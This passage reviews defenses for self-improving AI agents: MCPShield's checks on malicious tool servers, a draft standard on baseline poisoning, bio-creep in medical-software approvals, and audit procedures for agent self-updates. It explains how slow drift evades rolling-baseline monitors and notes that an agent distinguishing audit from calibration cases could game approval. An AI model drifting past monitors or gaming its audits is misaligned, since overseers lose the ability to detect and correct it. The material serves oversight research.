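*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the recent behavior of the outside services an agent uses with their behavior in an earlier period. It does not monitor the agent itself. These services, called servers, offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. A server can behave well until the agent trusts it and then turn malicious.

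MCPShield checks a server in three stages. Before the agent uses the server, MCPShield makes test calls to it with invented data. While a tool runs, MCPShield confines it to permitted files and network addresses and records what it does. After collecting a baseline of early calls, MCPShield periodically gives a language model a summary of how recent calls differ from that baseline. If the model's assessment of drift exceeds a threshold, MCPShield rejects the server.

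The test relevant to drift used 16 patterns of "rug pull," in which a malicious version replaces a trusted one. MCPShield stopped an average of 79 to 98 percent of these attacks, depending on which of six language models the agent used. The comparison with earlier calls caught only 1 to 27 percent of the attacks, but the other two stages had already stopped most of them. The comparison caught about 14 to 88 percent of those that got past the other stages, depending on the model. These last shares are rough because few attacks got that far.

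The comparison detected no attacks in the five other sets. It is useful mainly for servers that change over time, as Zhou and colleagues intended. But a replacement is an abrupt change, so the test doesn't show whether MCPShield would detect a server that gradually became harmful.

False alarms also depended heavily on the model. MCPShield wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless servers with GPT-4o mini and 29 percent with Qwen3-235B. These figures cover harmless servers in general, so they don't measure how often a legitimate update would raise an alarm. MCPShield's weakest point for a self-improving agent is that it relies on the agent's own model to make the judgments. If the agent retrained or replaced that model, its safety checks would change too, much as model updates disturbed Shire and Kim's frozen probes.

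*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed internet standard, describes a common format for recording agents' actions and comparing them with baselines. It lists baseline poisoning as a threat, and its definition is close to other researchers' definitions of gradual drift attacks. To counter this threat, a monitor must keep a long-term reference for the agent, separate from the short-term rolling baseline, and treat a large gap between the two as a warning sign. The monitor can also compare the agent with a group of similar agents.

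This would help in the tool-call example. Suppose the long-term reference stays at 20 calls and the monitor raises an alarm when the rolling average is 6 calls higher. If the agent's true average climbs by a tenth of a call per task, the alarm comes after about 80 tasks, when the true average is about 28. With only the moving average, the monitor raised about one alarm during the whole climb to 34. But an agent whose calls increased at the same rate because its tasks had legitimately become longer would trigger the alarm at the same point. If the long-term reference also updates, only more slowly, a patient enough attacker can move both.

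The draft relies partly on signed records to recognize honest change. Whoever deploys a new version of an agent must sign a record of it, and an abrupt shift in behavior without such a record triggers a warning. This suits an agent that changes only when its developers release an update, but a self-improving agent may alter its memory after every task. If each alteration counts as a deployment, almost any shift will have a record before it. If no alterations count, ordinary learning will look unauthorized. A signature also shows only who approved a change, so its value depends on how carefully that person audited the change.

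A peer group provides independent evidence about an agent as long as the other agents are independent of it. If one agent's baseline has drifted while 50 similar agents behave as before, the difference should stand out. The comparison is weaker when agents learn from one another. In Helm and colleagues' simulations, a hostile agent changed the other agents' answers, which would have shifted the peer group too.

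The document is an early proposal. Sharif submitted version 00 as an individual on 15 April 2026, with an expiry date of 17 October 2026. It had no formal standing in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and such drafts carry a notice to cite them only as work in progress. The document specifies a format but reports no tests of whether its defenses work.

### Which designs faced slow, deliberate drift

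The designs differ greatly in how much their tests reveal about gradual drift attacks:

| Design | Evidence used | Changes in the tests | Slow, deliberate drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive control charts | Recent behavior only | Simulated learning, with fast and slow attacks | Tested directly and largely missed |
| OpenEvoShield | Separate signals for attacks and normal behavior, plus correct labels | Simulated changes in three phases | Not tested |
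| CAPTURE | Source, timing, conversation history and the user's answers | Abrupt and gradual changes, mostly simulated | Some attempts succeeded, at an unknown rate |
| MCPShield | An earlier period of calls | Abrupt replacement of servers | Not tested |
| AEBA draft | Long-term reference, peer groups and signed records | None | Not tested |

The only design tested directly was a rolling baseline used alone, which had the least evidence to work with. Its failure is strong evidence against relying on that design, but it doesn't show that the others would fail. A long-term reference of the kind Sharif proposes might well have caught the 800-step attack, since the group's behavior ended up far from where it started. It might also have raised alarms throughout the run, as the frozen baseline did when the agents were only learning.

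## Replacing the baseline as an audited decision

A long-term reference catches slow drift only while it stays in place. Once an agent has legitimately changed, its operators need a new reference and must decide what to compare that reference with. Comparing each version only with the one before it is risky, because small tolerated losses add up. Suppose an agent refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, and its operators accept any update that lowers this rate by at most one percentage point. After 20 accepted updates, the rate could be down to 79 percent.

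### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. It can arise when a trial only has to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, and each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next trial. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same thing could happen to medical software that learns from new patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved such software only in a fixed form. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without a new review if they followed a protocol agreed in advance, but it didn't specify the protocol's rules for accepting updates.

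Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of sick patients it classifies as sick, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update counted as acceptable if it improved at least one of these measures and lowered the other by no more than five percentage points.

In one simulation, the manufacturer proposed steadily worse software over 200 rounds. Each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the version in use on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the declining measure alternating each round. Every proposal was therefore acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows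 the sensitivity of the software in use at the end. Its specificity was always within half a point of its sensitivity.

| Policy | Steady decline | Rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Accept every update | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
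| Compare with every approved version, with more testing allowed after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% |

When the proposals got steadily worse, comparing each one with the last approved version lost about seven points on both measures. Comparing with the original version prevented this loss but did badly when the quality of the proposals rose and fell. After the software had improved from 70 to 80 percent, this policy still accepted any update that compared well with the original 70 percent, so it lost most of the gains. A monitor that relies on one long-term reference could similarly miss a decline in an agent that has become safer over time.

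Comparing each update with every approved version worked well in both cases. With enough tests, some bad updates will pass by luck, so this policy also uses tests strict enough to keep the expected number of bad approvals in any 15-round window at or below 0.2.

Strict tests delay good updates. When Feng and colleagues simulated software that retrained on a growing set of patients, sensitivity averaged 82.5 percent over the run with strict tests and 92.2 percent when the manufacturer accepted every update. By the end, the two sensitivities were almost equal, at 95.2 and 95.8 percent. The delay seems acceptable for medical software, but it would matter more for an agent that improves every day.

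The error control also assumes that a better version stays better. In another simulation, every proposal was worse than the current software on average but better at certain times. The strict policy approved some of these proposals, and sensitivity averaged 68.7 percent, compared with 71.2 percent for software that never changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem. The earlier method controls errors only if the data distribution stays the same over the whole period, and a self-improving agent that moves on to new kinds of tasks is likely to violate that condition.

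Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

### From proposed change to permanent change

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) applies similar ideas to agents. Its method, Evidence-Governed Evolution, determines whether an agent may keep a change to its own prompts, memory, tools or workflow. The agent can propose any change but has no control over the audit.

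The auditors first freeze the proposed version, called the candidate. They then draw test cases that nobody used to build or tune it. If the agent learns the results and revises the candidate, those cases are no longer fresh, so the revised candidate needs new ones. The auditors must also fix the measures and passing marks before they see any results.

The candidate must pass two kinds of comparison. It must beat the current version by a meaningful amount on at least one main objective, such as completing tasks. It must also keep its protected capabilities, such as refusing harmful requests, within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version. The coding agent that Shao and colleagues tested would have failed the second kind because its refusals dropped sharply, however much its coding had improved.

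The next step corrects for errors in the scoring. Everyday scoring often relies on an evaluator, such as another language model, that may favor a candidate's style over its substance. The auditors therefore take a second set of fresh cases and score them both with this evaluator and with a more trustworthy procedure, such as an automatic check of the result or a panel of people. This calibration shows how far the evaluator overstates the candidate's advantage. With all scores between 0 and 1, the candidate's result is

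L = d − √(2 ln(1/e)/n) − w − √(8 ln(1/c)/m).

Here d is the candidate's average advantage across n cases, as judged by the everyday evaluator, and w is the average overstatement across m calibration cases. The two square roots allow for chance, and e and c are the accepted probabilities that each allowance is too small. A main objective passes if L is at least the minimum improvement, and a protected capability passes if L is no lower than minus the tolerance.

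Suppose the evaluator reports an advantage of 0.15 over 20,000 cases, and calibration on 80,000 cases shows that it overstates the advantage by 0.04. In a first audit with two metrics and an overall error limit of 5 percent, each of the two allowances for chance is about 0.022, so L is 0.15 − 0.04 − 2 × 0.022 = 0.066. This is enough if the minimum improvement is 0.05. With an overstatement of 0.08, L would be 0.026 and the candidate would fail.

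A candidate must also satisfy fixed rules, such as which tools and data it may use, and a high score can't make up for breaking one. If it passes every check, the operators run it in a trial with restricted traffic, permissions or spending. They commit to it only if it meets criteria set beforehand; otherwise they restore the previous version. Restoring that version doesn't recall an email or undo a payment, so Lonkar asks operators to identify irreversible actions before the trial begins.

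### Moving the reference without losing track

The fixed reference eventually goes out of date. It also can't preserve later gains, since a protected capability can improve, fall back to the reference level and still pass. Operators therefore need a way to replace the reference, which Kloft and Laskov's rule of restoring a safe state didn't provide.

Lonkar addresses this with a bridge test, which compares the proposed reference with the current one on fresh cases. The proposed reference may fall short on a protected capability only by a tolerance set in advance. The test draws on the same error budget as the audits of candidates. The approved references form a reference lineage, a recorded sequence in which each has passed a comparison with its predecessor.

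Each bridge test still compares a version only with the one before it, as in bio-creep. The difference is that the lineage keeps a running total of the permitted loss. If Q is the true average score on a protected capability, A is the version in use and A₀ is the original reference, then

Q(A) ≥ Q(A₀) − (ε + ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ).

Here ε is the tolerance for differences from the current reference, and each ρ is the tolerance at one past replacement. The bound follows from adding up the largest loss each comparison allows. With a current tolerance of 0.02 and five past replacements at 0.01 each, the total loss is at most 0.07, so an agent that originally refused 99 percent of harmful requests would still refuse at least 92 percent. The bound holds simultaneously across all audits and bridge tests with at least the probability the operators choose, such as 95 percent.

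The total permitted loss keeps growing, however, and would reach 0.52 after 50 replacements at the same tolerance. Operators could stop the growth by setting the bridge tolerance to zero, but a new reference would then have to be clearly better than the old one to pass, because the test subtracts its allowances for chance. Comparing with every approved version, as Feng and colleagues did, also stops the growth, but the agent must then keep passing comparisons with its oldest versions indefinitely.

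The sum is valid only if every bridge test uses the same metric and population of tasks. If the agent worked on short coding tasks under the first reference and manages whole projects under the fifth, the five losses measure different things. The comparison is most informative while the old reference still fits, as with biometric re-enrollment.

### What an audit costs

The method aims to keep the chance of ever accepting a bad candidate below a limit α, however many candidates the agent proposes. It does this by giving each audit a smaller share of the error budget than the last. With R metrics, the error probabilities in audit number j are

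e = c = 3α/(π²j²R).

These shares add up to α even over an endless series of audits. Rejecting a candidate or rolling back a change doesn't reset the count.

The number of cases depends on g, the amount by which the candidate's true result exceeds the passing mark. If the auditors divide this margin evenly between evaluation and calibration, a good candidate is almost certain to pass with

n ≥ 32 ln(1/e)/g² and m ≥ 128 ln(1/c)/g².

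For α = 0.05, two metrics and a margin of 0.1, each metric needs about 15,600 evaluation cases and 62,500 calibration cases at the first audit, rising to about 45,100 and 180,400 at the hundredth. Over the first 100 audits, the two metrics together need nearly 39 million cases.

Calibration takes the most work because every calibration case needs a score from the more trustworthy procedure. If people supplied those scores at one case a minute, the first audit would take about 1,040 hours of work per metric. An automatic check would take much less work, but then the everyday evaluator might be unnecessary. The same kind of bound implies that scoring about 3,900 cases directly with the trustworthy procedure would be enough for the first audit.

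These figures are worst-case requirements. They don't account for the possibility that the two kinds of scoring might agree on nearly every case, which would greatly reduce the uncertainty. Lonkar mentions tighter bounds and a fixed maximum number of audits as possible savings, and accepts that a claim of practical efficiency would need measured costs. As it stands, the method could suit an agent that saves up its changes for an occasional release, but it couldn't keep up with one that rewrites its memory after every task.

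### A simulation with known answers

Lonkar tested the method on simulated scores. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Beneficial candidates truly improved the main objective by 0.25, harmful ones worsened it by 0.10, and the passing mark was an improvement of 0.05. The everyday evaluator overstated every candidate's result by 0, 0.10 or 0.25.

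With an overstatement of 0.25, a harmful candidate appeared to improve the objective by 0.15, and the method without calibration accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. At the two lower levels of overstatement, it accepted none, because harmful candidates scored no better than zero on average. The full method accepted no harmful candidates at any level.

The full method also accepted every beneficial candidate with 20,000 or 80,000 cases of each kind per metric. With 5,000 of each, it accepted between 53 and 76 percent, depending on the overstatement. That spread is odd because calibration should cancel the overstatement on average, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall finding that power fell.

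A second test broke the method's assumption that the evaluator is equally biased on audit and calibration cases. The evaluator overstated results by 0.25 in the audit but by only 0.05 on the calibration cases, and this time all ten candidates in each campaign were harmful. The full method accepted at least one of them in every campaign, even with 100,000 cases of each kind. Calibration therefore depends on how closely the two sets of cases match, and an agent that could tell them apart might exploit the difference.

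Nobody has yet tested the method on a real agent, as Lonkar states. The simulation shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, which the mathematics already implied. It can't show whether auditors could find enough fresh, independent cases, or whether calibration would catch the errors real evaluators make. For instance, tasks from the same user or session tend to be similar, so they provide less evidence than the formulas assume.

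The guarantee also covers only the capabilities that the auditors chose to measure. An audit would have caught the leaky tool that one *SEABench* agent wrote for itself only if the audit measured privacy protection and included tasks that used the tool. Averages can also hide rare disasters. A catastrophe in one of 10,000 cases lowers an average score by at most 0.0001, so Lonkar recommends separate hard limits for such events.

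### The monitor still needs its own baseline

Evidence-Governed Evolution audits versions of the agent but doesn't adjust the monitor's alarm threshold. In the tool-call example, an audit could approve the version that averages 34 calls, but a monitor with a frozen baseline would keep flagging most of that version's harmless tasks.

The approval is a better reason to rebaseline than the monitor's own scores, because someone has examined what the new version does. But the approval doesn't make the monitor effective again. Once the operators move the baseline to 34 calls, the monitor will still miss misuse at that level, even though the agent has kept all its protected capabilities.

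A bridge test for the monitor itself would have to compare what the old and new baselines detect. The closest example among the monitors is Shire and Kim's use of held-back harmful requests, which revealed detection losses that harmless requests couldn't.

Lonkar doesn't allow a candidate to change itself during the limited trial, because the version in the trial would no longer be the one that passed the audit. The same problem arises if the agent keeps learning after the operators commit to it. Each new version then needs its own audit or some other justified way of controlling the changes, so a monitor has to cover the time between audits.

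### Which version the law uses

US medical device law already specifies which version of a device to use in some comparisons. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends comparing each modified device with both the original device and the last modified version. The current edition (2025) keeps the same basic plan, which describes the changes, their expected impact and the methods.

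Each comparison addresses the main failure in one of Feng and colleagues' two simulations. Comparing with the original limits a steady decline, and comparing with the last version blocks a sudden loss of later gains. Performance could still slide slowly back to the original level and pass both comparisons. Under the 2024 guidance, manufacturers should also assess the cumulative impact of all planned changes, keep test data away from developers, and record any change that fails its tests and leave it out of the device.

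A separate rule covers new devices, many of which reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, only the version the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan can be the predicate. A manufacturer therefore can't move the legal reference through a series of its own updates. According to the 2024 guidance, a modified device can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. That review works somewhat like a bridge test, although the rule doesn't require a running total of small differences across successive clearances.

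These plans fit a self-improving agent poorly. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and suggests clear boundaries for any changes the software makes automatically. An agent that writes its own tools may produce changes that nobody could have listed in advance.

The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes planned from unplanned change. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For high-risk systems, such as agents that screen job applicants, the baseline is therefore the system as first assessed, plus the changes planned at that time. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

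Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that a high-risk agent whose behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. This is their reading of the law, not a ruling by a court or regulator. A reference lineage would help a provider trace how an agent had changed, but it wouldn't settle which changes count as substantial. As of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents that change their behavior while running, so providers had to judge for themselves where planned adaptation ended.
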